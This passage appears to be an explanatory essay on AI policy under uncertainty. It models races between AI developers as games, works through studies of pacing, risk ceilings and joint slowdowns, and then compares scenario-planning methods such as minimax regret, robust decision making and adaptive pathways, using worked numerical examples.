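The laboratory deciding whether to publish its model weights expected 3.2 from publishing at once and 4.2 from waiting a year to learn how common misuse would be. Suppose a competitor publishes a similar model during that year with probability *c*, leaving the laboratory with nothing to gain. Waiting is then worth 4.2(1 − *c*), so the laboratory should publish at once if *c* is above 24 per cent. If it also cares about the damage from the competitor's model, which averages 3, waiting is worth 4.2(1 − *c*)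 − 3*c* and the threshold drops to 14 per cent. The competitor can do the same calculation, so two laboratories that would both prefer to wait may publish because each expects the other to.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) analyses the race to AGI as this kind of loss of option value. He calculates how much of the damage from ruin a developer would have to bear itself before waiting became worthwhile again.

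### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to wait for safety evidence or proceed without it. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. (The numbers are invented.)

| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by waiting. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by waiting. A should proceed either way, and so should B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A safety study due next year won't affect either developer's decision, because both will have proceeded before the results arrive.

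If the payoff from proceeding alone falls from 4 to 2 and everything else stays the same, a developer who expects the other to wait gets 3 by waiting and only 2 by proceeding, so waiting together is stable. Proceeding together is stable too, because a developer who waits while the other proceeds still gets 0 instead of 1. The outcome now depends on whether each developer trusts the other to wait. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* to A and proceeding is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should wait if *p* is above one half. If the payoff from proceeding alone fell further, to 1, A should wait if *p* is above one third.

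A regulator could lower that payoff by refusing to license a system that a company built in breach of an agreed pause, and a legislature could lower it by making developers liable for more of the harm they cause. Firms could also lower it by adopting a windfall clause, a promise to donate much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses the clause as a way to reduce what firms risk by losing the race. A winner who had to give away half of the 4 would be left with 2. Compensating the loser would not be enough by itself, because if the developer left behind got 2 instead of 0, the other would still gain by going alone.

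The danger can also lower the payoff of going alone. If going alone carries more than a one-in-four chance of a catastrophe that leaves the developer with nothing, the 4 is worth less than 3. A developer who puts the chance at 10 per cent values it at 3.6 and proceeds. Two companies with identical commercial interests may therefore behave differently because they disagree about the danger. People who defend racing often argue that "if we don't build it, they will". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison in its title. In this game, whether the comparison holds depends on how much a developer would gain by going alone.

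### How information can do harm

Good's guarantee about free evidence holds only if gathering the evidence does not affect the events that determine success, and in a contest it often does.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave a classic example of harmful information in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). People who don't know which of them will suffer a loss can insure one another. If someone announces the victim's name before they sign an agreement, the others no longer have a reason to sign, and everyone loses insurance they would have wanted before the announcement.

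The same thing can happen to the two developers. Suppose that going alone brings 4 to the developer that is ahead and 1 to the one behind, and that neither knows which it is. Going alone is then worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 each gets if both wait, so both can wait. Now an evaluator publishes a free and accurate ranking. The leader proceeds because it would get 4, and the follower then proceeds because it would otherwise get 0. Both end up with 1 instead of the 3 they could have had by waiting.

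Neither developer can protect itself by ignoring the ranking, since the harm comes from what the other does with it. Each also has a reason to learn the ranking in secret. A developer that alone knew it would proceed when ahead and wait when behind, and would average 3.5, while the other's average would fall to 1.5.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a similar result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can speed up by skimping on safety. The danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. Each team chooses only once and cannot react to what it later sees rivals do. More recent models allow such reactions, which makes some kinds of information useful.

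### Stopping when the other side can see it

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

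They model two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Development brings a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both eventually stop, because a firm at the critical point knows its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop as well.

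Competition still takes firms further than they would otherwise go. In one of the paper's examples, firms that always split the market evenly stop when the disaster rate reaches 0.3 per period. If a technical lead wins customers, firms may continue until the rate reaches 0.8.

The result gets much worse if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on unaware, and the danger continues. When detection is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

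Trust matters as it did in the simple game. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection does not always help at the intermediate level, because it can at first tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop, which destroys the equilibrium in which both stop early. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

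A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the most capable system is ahead of it. Firms can *pace*, meaning they develop no faster than safety research allows. When racing carries little danger, it is the only stable outcome from an even start. When the danger is high, pacing is stable and racing forever is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable.

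One of their examples lies in the middle range. For firms that start level, pacing together is worth 0.40 for each unit of initial profit and racing is worth about 0.345, so both would gain about 16 per cent from pacing. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down alone, lets its rival catch up and then resumes racing gets only 0.340, so it loses by slowing down.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by matching its speed. A firm that can develop a system internally for months before anyone outside knows can build a lead that its rival's later retaliation won't erase, so secrecy makes pacing harder. In the middle range, pacing survives only if rivals learn of such work quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an evaluator who works inside the company.

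This result need not conflict with *Racing to the Precipice*, because the two concern different information. A leader that sees a ranking learns that it would gain by breaking away, whereas a firm that learns a rival is still keeping to an agreed speed has a reason to do the same. An inspector could in principle report whether each company has kept to the agreement without publishing who is ahead.

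### More competitors, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. The paper also identifies a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

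A small example, again with invented numbers, shows how that can happen. Suppose four firms race for a prize worth 20, each with an equal chance of winning, and the race carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which every firm would lose 100. Each firm's expected result is 5 − 10 = −5. A firm that withdraws while the others continue gives up its 5 and, if the risk stays the same, still faces the expected loss of 10, so it stays in the race. Dziuda gives this explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. It could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, and ask for rules that would also bind their competitors.

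In this model, a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. But Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because the others slow only part of the way. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff" in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. When they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule chosen in their joint interest, it lasts 69 months and the probability is about 4 per cent.

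The 18 months are an assumption, since Gan sets the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories choose that speed. The model then estimates how far they would slow down if they acted together. It attributes the difference between racing and acting together to two causes. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and each improves its chance of winning by going faster. The second cause, competition for the prize, accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in catastrophe probability, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, that share falls to 44 per cent.

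### A deadline set by the rival

If nobody can bind the rival, a regulator can delay its own developers only until the rival catches up. The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator can promise under that limit. It considers a pair of promises, a *risk ceiling* and a *development deadline*. The ceiling limits the monthly rate at which a catastrophe could occur. The deadline limits how many months late any stage of AI capability may arrive, because a rival could otherwise overtake at that stage.

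Both promises depend on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured how much it reduces risk. A short delay adds a lot of protection if the research is productive, but meeting the same ceiling could take years if it is weak. The regulator has to write the rule before finding out which is true, so the promises are certain to hold only if they hold at the lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out.

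Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the rival allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its safety findings accumulate and make every later model less dangerous.

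The minimum requirement follows in a few steps:

- Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a catastrophe rate of 2.82 a month. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe within one month would be about 94 per cent.
- The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for all companies together. The unprotected rate is about 57 times as high.
- Safety research therefore has to halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is roughly 57.
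- At the productivity Gan fits to the scenario, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety needs 2.9 months for each halving. It needs at least 17.2 months in total.
- Since 30 months are available, the research could be somewhat less productive and still succeed. The lowest possible level is 17.2/30, or about 0.57 of the fitted productivity.

In symbols, with *h* for the final model's unprotected rate, *c* for the ceiling, *m* for the fastest monthly gain in protection at the fitted productivity, *T* for the full-speed duration and *L* for the allowed delay, the productivity *a* (as a share of the fitted value) must satisfy

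a ≥ ln(h/c) / [m(T + L)]

With Gan's figures, this is 4.05/(0.236 × 30) = 0.57. A regulator that cannot rule out a productivity of 0.5 cannot guarantee both promises, whatever rule it chooses. Applying the same formula to other delays shows how much this result depends on the rival.

| Delay the rival allows | Months available | Lowest productivity that could work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.96 |
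| 6 months | 24 | 0.72 |
| 12 months | 30 | 0.57 |
| 24 months | 42 | 0.41 |

A regulator with a close rival needs much better evidence that safety research works. Loosening the ceiling helps only modestly, because doubling it removes just one halving, or 2.9 months of work.

### Learn, then replay

The figure of 0.57 is necessary but may not be sufficient, because it assumes all computing power goes to safety for the whole 30 months, leaving none for development. Gan therefore looks for a plan that would work, and calls it *learn-then-replay*.

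For the first 12 months, the laboratory stops improving capabilities and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the same development path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. The supply of computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples during the one-year delay, and following the path takes one eighth of the supply instead of one half. The other seven eighths go to safety research until month 30.

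This plan fulfils both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. At the fitted value, the risk is 2 per cent. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor proved that none exists.

Customers get nothing from the laboratory for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value of its services. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could choose a version with 7.5 months of initial learning, which would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 per cent. Better evidence about safety research is therefore valuable even before anyone finds a dangerous model, because it determines how much delay and lost service the regulator has to demand.

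Learn-then-replay relies on early knowledge continuing to protect later models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capabilities grow, the plan needs productivity above the fitted value. Bostrom argues for a late pause for a related reason, that researchers learn more from stronger systems. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause and finds that starting immediately is best in the main scenario. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of early knowledge fades, the best start moves to month 9.2. Starting then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting immediately.

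Slowing down can even do harm if safety research produces nothing useful, because the laboratory then spends longer with each dangerous model without gaining any protection. In the scenario, a one-year delay from limiting research computing raises the risk by 5.4 points.

### Where the numbers come from

The results depend mainly on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, rather than on measurements. These judgments include the 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent risk, the one year a rival would need to catch up, and a 40 per cent risk under a system of outside safety assessments. Gan derives the fitted productivity from the 40 per cent figure by assuming that the assessments are equivalent to a 12-month pause.

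Other forecasters put the danger much lower, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent in the surveys of AI researchers cited in the paper. Gan finds that a lower full-speed risk leaves the productivity limits unchanged, but only because the ceiling on acceptable risk falls in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25 per cent and a regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492, the same formula would require about 10.5 months of learning and a productivity of only 0.35, making the regulator's task much easier.

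The model also assumes compliance and that the rival acts on a fixed date. A real rival might slow down if the leader did, or speed up if it saw a chance to overtake.

A laboratory can do some safety work whatever its rival does. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking computing power from customers instead of from capability research, so that every capability arrives on its original date. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the laboratory does most of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent. In the cases tested, the regulator also loses little by committing to a constant division of computing power before knowing how well safety research works, unless safety work also advances capabilities. A 51 per cent risk is still very high, but the laboratory loses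 no time in the race by taking this step.

### Proposals to slow down together

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to gain time by slowing everyone. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested several rules for the United States, including a pause, a nine-month lag on the models that companies use for AI research, and a ceiling of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month.

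In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued that slower capability gains could provide an extra year or two for safety research and testing. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed evaluators embedded in companies, coordination within the industry and then global cooperation, and Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators on its own. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon said they supported pacing.

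These proposals would affect different parts of the waiting game. Embedded evaluators would let a company find out sooner that a rival has stopped waiting. A common rule with penalties, such as an adaptive speed limit for every developer, would reduce the gain from not waiting. International verification tools matter because a rule in one country does not stop a rival in another.

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals will press ahead. It is strongest against a slowdown by one company or one country. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at only four to eight months and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up, which leaves little room for a long pause. Against a joint slowdown, the objection becomes that nobody could verify or enforce it. *Pacing the Frontier* asks governments to help build the tools for doing so, which implies that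 they do not yet exist.

Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms' profits. The concern is reasonable, and the racing models do not remove it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation sometimes improves welfare, so a policy that reduces the danger may also enrich incumbents. Whether a company profits from a rule is therefore weak evidence about whether the rule is good for everyone else.

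Complete openness would be a different remedy. In Gan's model of racing laboratories, if all the laboratories published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the jointly chosen pace. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they released.

A joint pause might also leave a large stock of unused computing power, which could make development very fast once the agreement ended. Gan finds that this faster development can lower the risk, because laboratories pass through the most dangerous stages more quickly. But Gan assumes that the danger of each advance does not depend on its speed. If rushed advances are more dangerous, the pause could increase the risk.

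On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much by going faster. Even requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the modelled risk only from 75 to about 54 per cent, whereas a common limit on capability research would lower it to 4 per cent. The Accord's audits could do more for pacing if auditors also told the companies how fast the others were developing unreleased systems, but the Accord would still not cover foreign developers.

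## Preparing for several AI scenarios at once

Nobody yet knows whether AI developers will slow down together or keep racing, or how capable their systems will be in five years. A government can still look for a plan that works tolerably well in each case. Planners in fields such as defence and water management have developed methods for this that start from a range of possible futures instead of a single forecast.

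In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend such methods under *deep uncertainty*, where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible states are, or which outcomes are better. AI fits this description fairly well. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, points to a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Specialists and people with strong forecasting records argued for months and exchanged millions of words, but their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

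### Scenario planning

In scenario planning, a planner picks the uncertainties that matter most to a decision, gives each a few possible values, and combines those values into a small set of scenarios. The planner then works out how each candidate strategy would turn out in every scenario and records where it meets a chosen definition of success.

The economist Anton Korinek has considered three futures: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. Anthropic has considered three others, in which making AI safe is easy, moderately hard or very hard. Convergence Analysis combines the two sets into a grid of nine scenarios. The combinations matter because the timeline someone prefers may depend on how hard safety is. Someone who generally prefers AGI in 20 years might prefer it in five if safety proved easy, since the benefits would come sooner.

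If the grid shows that a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, the planner has to ask which group is more likely. That is a pivotal question for forecasters to work on.

The number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable as planners consider more features. Hua and Belfield, studying whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops, chose five features that could combine in 486 ways. They assessed the features mostly one at a time, so they may have missed effects that appear only in combination. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 features of advanced AI, which gave 15,116,544 scenarios. They surveyed experts and used a computational method to find four scenarios that represented clusters of the experts' forecasts. These four are only as good a guide to the future as the forecasts behind them, and people often use scenarios because they distrust such forecasts.

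### Comparing plans by regret

One way to compare plans across a set of scenarios is to calculate each plan's *regret* in each scenario, which is the gap between the plan's result and the best result possible in that scenario.

The readiness example has two scenarios, fast AI and slow AI. In the two-stage plan, the government pays 3 now for the parts of the work that take a long time. It pays another 8 to finish the work only if it learns in year two that AI will be fast.

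| Plan | Cost if AI is fast | Cost if AI is slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Two-stage plan | 41 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The two-stage plan is never more than 3 worse than the best plan, though it is not the best in either scenario. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as *minimax regret*. The two-stage plan is the choice under this rule, which doesn't require estimating the probability of fast AI.

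The two-stage plan has the lowest expected cost over a wide range of probabilities. If the probability of fast AI is *q*, the plan costs 3 + 38*q* on average. That is less than the 100*q* for doing nothing if *q* is above about 0.05, and less than the 10 + 30*q* for full preparation if *q* is below 0.875. Lempert and colleagues advise analysts who use probabilities to ask how much those probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. Here they would have to change a lot, provided the answer does arrive in year two.

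Minimax regret has known faults. Lempert and colleagues point out that when a group uses the rule, it gives a view the same weight however many people hold it, and that participants can manipulate the result by misstating how seriously they take particular futures. The rule can also be too sensitive to unlikely disasters.

Adding a plan that nobody will pick can even change which plan the rule selects. Suppose a stronger form of preparation costs 25 and reduces the loss from fast AI to 5. The lowest possible cost in the fast case is now 30, so the two-stage plan's regret in that case rises from 1 to 11. Full preparation has a regret of 10 in both cases, and the stronger measure has a regret of 25 if AI is slow, so the rule now selects full preparation. Yet at a 20 per cent chance of fast AI, the two-stage plan still has the lowest expected cost, at 10.6. A regret table is therefore more useful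 for finding weak plans than for making the final choice.

### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

*Robust decision making*, the method that Lempert and colleagues developed at the policy research organisation RAND, replaces the handful of scenarios with hundreds or even millions that a computer generates. It seeks a *robust* plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. The analysts need four inputs:

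- The uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, such as the speed of AI progress.
- The actions available to the decision-makers.
- The possible relationships between actions, uncertainties and results, usually in the form of a computer model.
- The measures by which the various parties would judge the results.

The analysts propose a plan, and the computer searches for futures in which it does badly. The analysts then change the plan, often by adding a rule for adjusting it later, and search again. They finish with a plan and a description of the futures in which it would still fail, so anyone who adopts the plan can see what risks they are taking.

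The 2003 book applies this approach to economic development and the environment over the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for people with opposing views. Lempert and colleagues rejected several candidate plans before finding a promising one, which sets ten-year targets for environmental performance and adjusts policy every year to meet them, as long as costs stay within limits. The plan did well when judged by four sets of values, and the experts also invented surprises to test it. The book presents the exercise as a demonstration and makes no policy recommendations from it.

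They warn that the analysis is most likely to go wrong if the scenarios are too similar, and would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One correctly expected businesses to communicate by electrical transmission, while another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. Nobody at the time could have known which prediction to believe.

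The readiness example shows how much leaving out a scenario can matter. Suppose the disruption could also come at the beginning of year three instead of the end. A government that prepared fully from the start would be ready just in time and would pay 40. Under the two-stage plan, preparation would be unfinished, and the government would pay 11 for it plus 100 for the disruption. That is 71 more than full preparation would have cost, so the plan's regret is 71, compared with 60 for doing nothing. The two-stage plan had the smallest maximum regret in the original table, but with this scenario added it has the largest.

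A planner using minimax regret would switch to full preparation however unlikely the early disruption was. On expected cost, with a 20 per cent chance of fast AI, the two-stage plan remains the cheapest unless the disruption comes early in more than about 39 per cent of the fast futures. But a search would reveal the two-stage plan's weakness to early disruption only if an analyst had thought to vary the date.

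A model of how policy affects AI risk is the hardest input to supply, because it would rest on judgments like those behind Gan's estimates for racing laboratories. Searching through millions of scenarios can show which of those judgments a plan depends on, but it does not make them more reliable.

Some decision-makers don't want a robust plan. Lempert and colleagues give the example of entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal for a chance of great wealth and care most about the few futures in which they could win. An AI company that has fallen behind its competitors may think the same way, so a plan that suits the public may not suit the company.

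### Planning when to change course

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) argues that even a robust plan is likely to fail if it is fixed and the future differs from the ones planners considered. Policymakers usually improvise changes at that point. Under the *adaptive pathways* method, they work out possible sequences of actions beforehand.

The method depends on the idea of a *tipping point*, the conditions under which an action no longer meets its objectives. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's *sell-by date*, and it differs between scenarios. Planners proceed as follows:

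1. They define success in terms they can measure, and identify the main uncertainties.
2. They estimate when current policy would fall short in each scenario.
3. They list possible actions and estimate a sell-by date for each.
4. They link actions into pathways, so that a new action takes over when the previous one stops working.
5. They choose a few preferred pathways and decide what to do now to keep them open.
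6. They decide what to monitor, and which readings should set off the next action.

The inputs are objectives, scenarios that unfold over time, possible actions, and a model or expert judgment of how long each action will last. The main output looks like a metro map, with stations where policymakers can change from one action to another. A scorecard compares the costs and side effects of the routes, and the final plan separates what to do now from what can wait.

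Haasnoot and colleagues apply this to the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They define success as a century without floods, with water shortages no more than about once in ten years and no damage to nature. They estimate that current policy will last about 30 years and that improvements could add another ten. To prevent floods as the sea rises, the government could let the lake rise too and strengthen the dikes, so that excess water still drains by gravity. Alternatively, it could keep the lake at its present level and install much larger pumps. The map shows in advance that choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more fresh water for droughts.

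The study is a simplified illustration that relies partly on expert judgment and assumes steady change. There is also no quick way to prove that a planning method works. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier RAND study's observation that even following one plan for years proves little without a competing plan for comparison.

AI policies may have much earlier and less certain sell-by dates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government relies on AI companies to make their models refuse dangerous requests. This stops working once anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, which might happen in 12 to 36 months. The next measure takes 18 months to set up. If the policy stops working in month 12, there will be a six-month gap even if the government starts on the next measure now. If it stops working in month 24, the government has to start by month six. The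 Dutch planners could accept a rough estimate of a tipping point because they had decades to prepare. When the range of possible dates is longer than the lead time, the government may not be able to tell from a rough estimate whether it has any time left.

### Which AI policies depend on the timeline

RAND has since applied this approach to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorts policies by how much their value depends on when transformative AI arrives. The report reviews published work and does not test the policies, so the sorting is a matter of judgment. Large language models drafted most of the text. Human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and citations, and revised the drafts, correcting problems that included invented references and overconfident claims.

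| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Useful on any timeline | Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capability trends, forums for international coordination, safety research |
| Dependent on a timeline | Strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that transformative AI will come soon; wait-and-see on workforce policy, which assumes that it will come later |

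Sarma and colleagues also recommend different timing for different policy areas. Security policy should respond when a system demonstrates a dangerous capability, so governments need access to models before release. Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue steadily, because programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart. Labour policy can respond to visible changes in jobs and wages, but only if governments have already created fiscal room, retraining capacity and benefits that workers can take from job to job, which requires years of legislation and administration.

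Most of the policies in the first group help governments understand AI or talk to one another. This makes them useful in many futures, but they may be too weak in the worst ones. A government evaluator who finds that a model is dangerous cannot keep it off the market without legal powers or the company's cooperation. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

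A plan with low regret can still have the same weakness. If AI is fast, the two-stage plan has a regret of only 1 because none of the original plans does much better, but the government loses 41. A government that finds that loss unacceptable needs to look for stronger options.

### Whether the costs of error are lopsided

A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too little would do much more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and governments may regulate chaotically. If governments prepare early and it arrives in 2050, they will have bought evaluation equipment and hired technical staff sooner than necessary, but both will still be useful.

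Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and restrictions may hold back open-source developers and people who use AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread thinly and nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. The argument that doing too little would be much worse than doing too much can also be used to justify almost any precaution, since its advocates can always point to a possible catastrophe.

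Hidden costs can reverse the decision in the readiness example. Full preparation is better than doing nothing if the chance of fast AI is above about 14 per cent. If full preparation also has hidden costs of 5, the threshold rises to 21 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 20 per cent would then do better doing nothing than preparing fully.

The objection that expected-cost reasoning can justify any precaution becomes stronger as the claimed loss grows. Suppose someone says that a disaster would cost 100,000 and that a measure would prevent 70 per cent of the damage. Even if the disaster had only a one in a thousand chance of happening, this would justify spending 70 on the measure. Someone else who named an equally large disaster could use the same reasoning to support the opposite action.

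One way to limit the argument is to count only the damage that earlier measures would not prevent. Once the government has prepared fully, the remaining loss from fast AI is 30, so with a 20 per cent chance of fast AI, no further precaution against it can be worth more than 6. This limit does little to prevent overspending if the remaining loss is human extinction, because even a very small reduction in the risk would appear to be worth a great deal. The case for a measure then depends on evidence that it reduces the risk at all.

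Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for actions that are valuable in many scenarios, rather than siding with either argument in general. On security, however, they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building AI evaluation capacity too early. That reasoning is persuasive for evaluation, which is fairly cheap and doesn't prevent anyone from releasing anything. It would be less persuasive for a strict licensing law, which could do much more harm if adopted too early.

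### Hedging without betting

In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord advises hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI by giving that scenario extra weight. He wants governments, universities and civil society to do more of this hedging because the world would be least prepared if transformative AI came soon. Someone who bets on early arrival goes further and neglects the later scenarios.

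He uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast to show why planners should not settle on a single date. The forecast implies a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later still. A planner who assumed the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong. They would have no protection if AI came sooner, and would pass up projects that are useful only if it came later.

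A late arrival would also happen in a different world. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may have built a strong chip industry in response to US export controls, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. Ord therefore thinks people planning for long timelines should be more open to ideas that would not work today and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now.

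He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early arrival instead of hedging against it, though he admits he doesn't know everything they are working on. Betting on an early arrival can damage their credibility if they become associated with a particular year and it passes without incident. It can also lead them to neglect slow projects such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book.

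Ord's five-year book project keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value despite the risk of coming too late. If the book would be worth 10 on time and a quicker project would be worth 5, the book is still the better choice, with an expected value of 8. This assumes that a late book is worthless and that the quicker project is certain to finish in time.

On Kokotajlo's forecast, AI that matches top human experts is more likely than not to exist by 2031, when a book begun in 2026 would take effect. To be the better choice, the book would then have to be more than twice as valuable as the quicker project. That is demanding, but Ord thinks it is not unusual for someone's best option to be several times better than the next best. He guesses that a project needing five to ten years would remain the best choice about half the time. However, fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will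 later, so immediate work may be worth more, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late.

### Limiting the damage

*Resilience* is a society's ability to absorb a shock and adapt to it. Measures that increase it can be useful even when nobody knows which danger will come first. For example, a vaccine plant would help against both a natural epidemic and a pathogen designed with the help of AI.

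Such everyday benefits can make an expensive precaution robust. Suppose full preparation in the readiness example also brings a benefit of 8 whether AI is fast or slow, but only once the work is complete. Its net cost if AI is slow falls from 10 to 2, which is less than the 3 that the government would spend on an unfinished first stage. The largest regret from full preparation is then smaller than the largest regret from the two-stage plan. If the everyday benefit were more than 10, full preparation would be better than doing nothing in both scenarios, so the government could justify it without a forecast.

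Resilience also affects how dangerous a new AI capability is. Sarma and colleagues, citing *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, point out that a capability's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on practical barriers to using it. Fixing software flaws quickly is one such barrier. Resilience works less well against harms that nobody can repair or that spread faster than people can respond.

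### When the budget cannot cover every scenario

A government that takes a cheap first step against each of several AI dangers, so as to cover many scenarios, also has to be able to afford the later steps. Suppose it faces three dangers, each with the same costs and the same 20 per cent probability as fast AI in the readiness example, and has 22 to spend on preparation. It can buy the first stage for all three and have enough left to finish preparing for one, or buy the first stage for two and have enough left to finish both.

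The table gives the average total cost, including losses from the dangers themselves.

| Plan | If the dangers are independent | If all three come together or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| First stage for three, money to finish one | 38.7 | 56.6 |
| First stage for two, money to finish both | 41.2 | 41.2 |

If the dangers are independent, the chance that more than one will occur is only about 10 per cent, so it makes sense to start preparing for all three. If they occur together, the government will have paid for the first stage of two preparations that it cannot afford to complete, and it would have done better to ignore one danger from the beginning.

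AI dangers may well arise at the same time, because the same advance in capability could help people attack computer networks and design pathogens, and could also displace office workers. In that case, the ability to raise money quickly would be worth more than an extra first step. If the government could raise another 11 in an emergency, it could start preparing for all three dangers and finish whichever preparations it needed. The average cost would be 31.8 whether the dangers came separately or together.

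## Which observations would change which decisions

A government that has taken cheap first steps against several AI dangers still has to decide which of them to follow up. It can leave that until the evidence is in, or it can write down beforehand what it would need to see. A complete record for one decision has seven entries:

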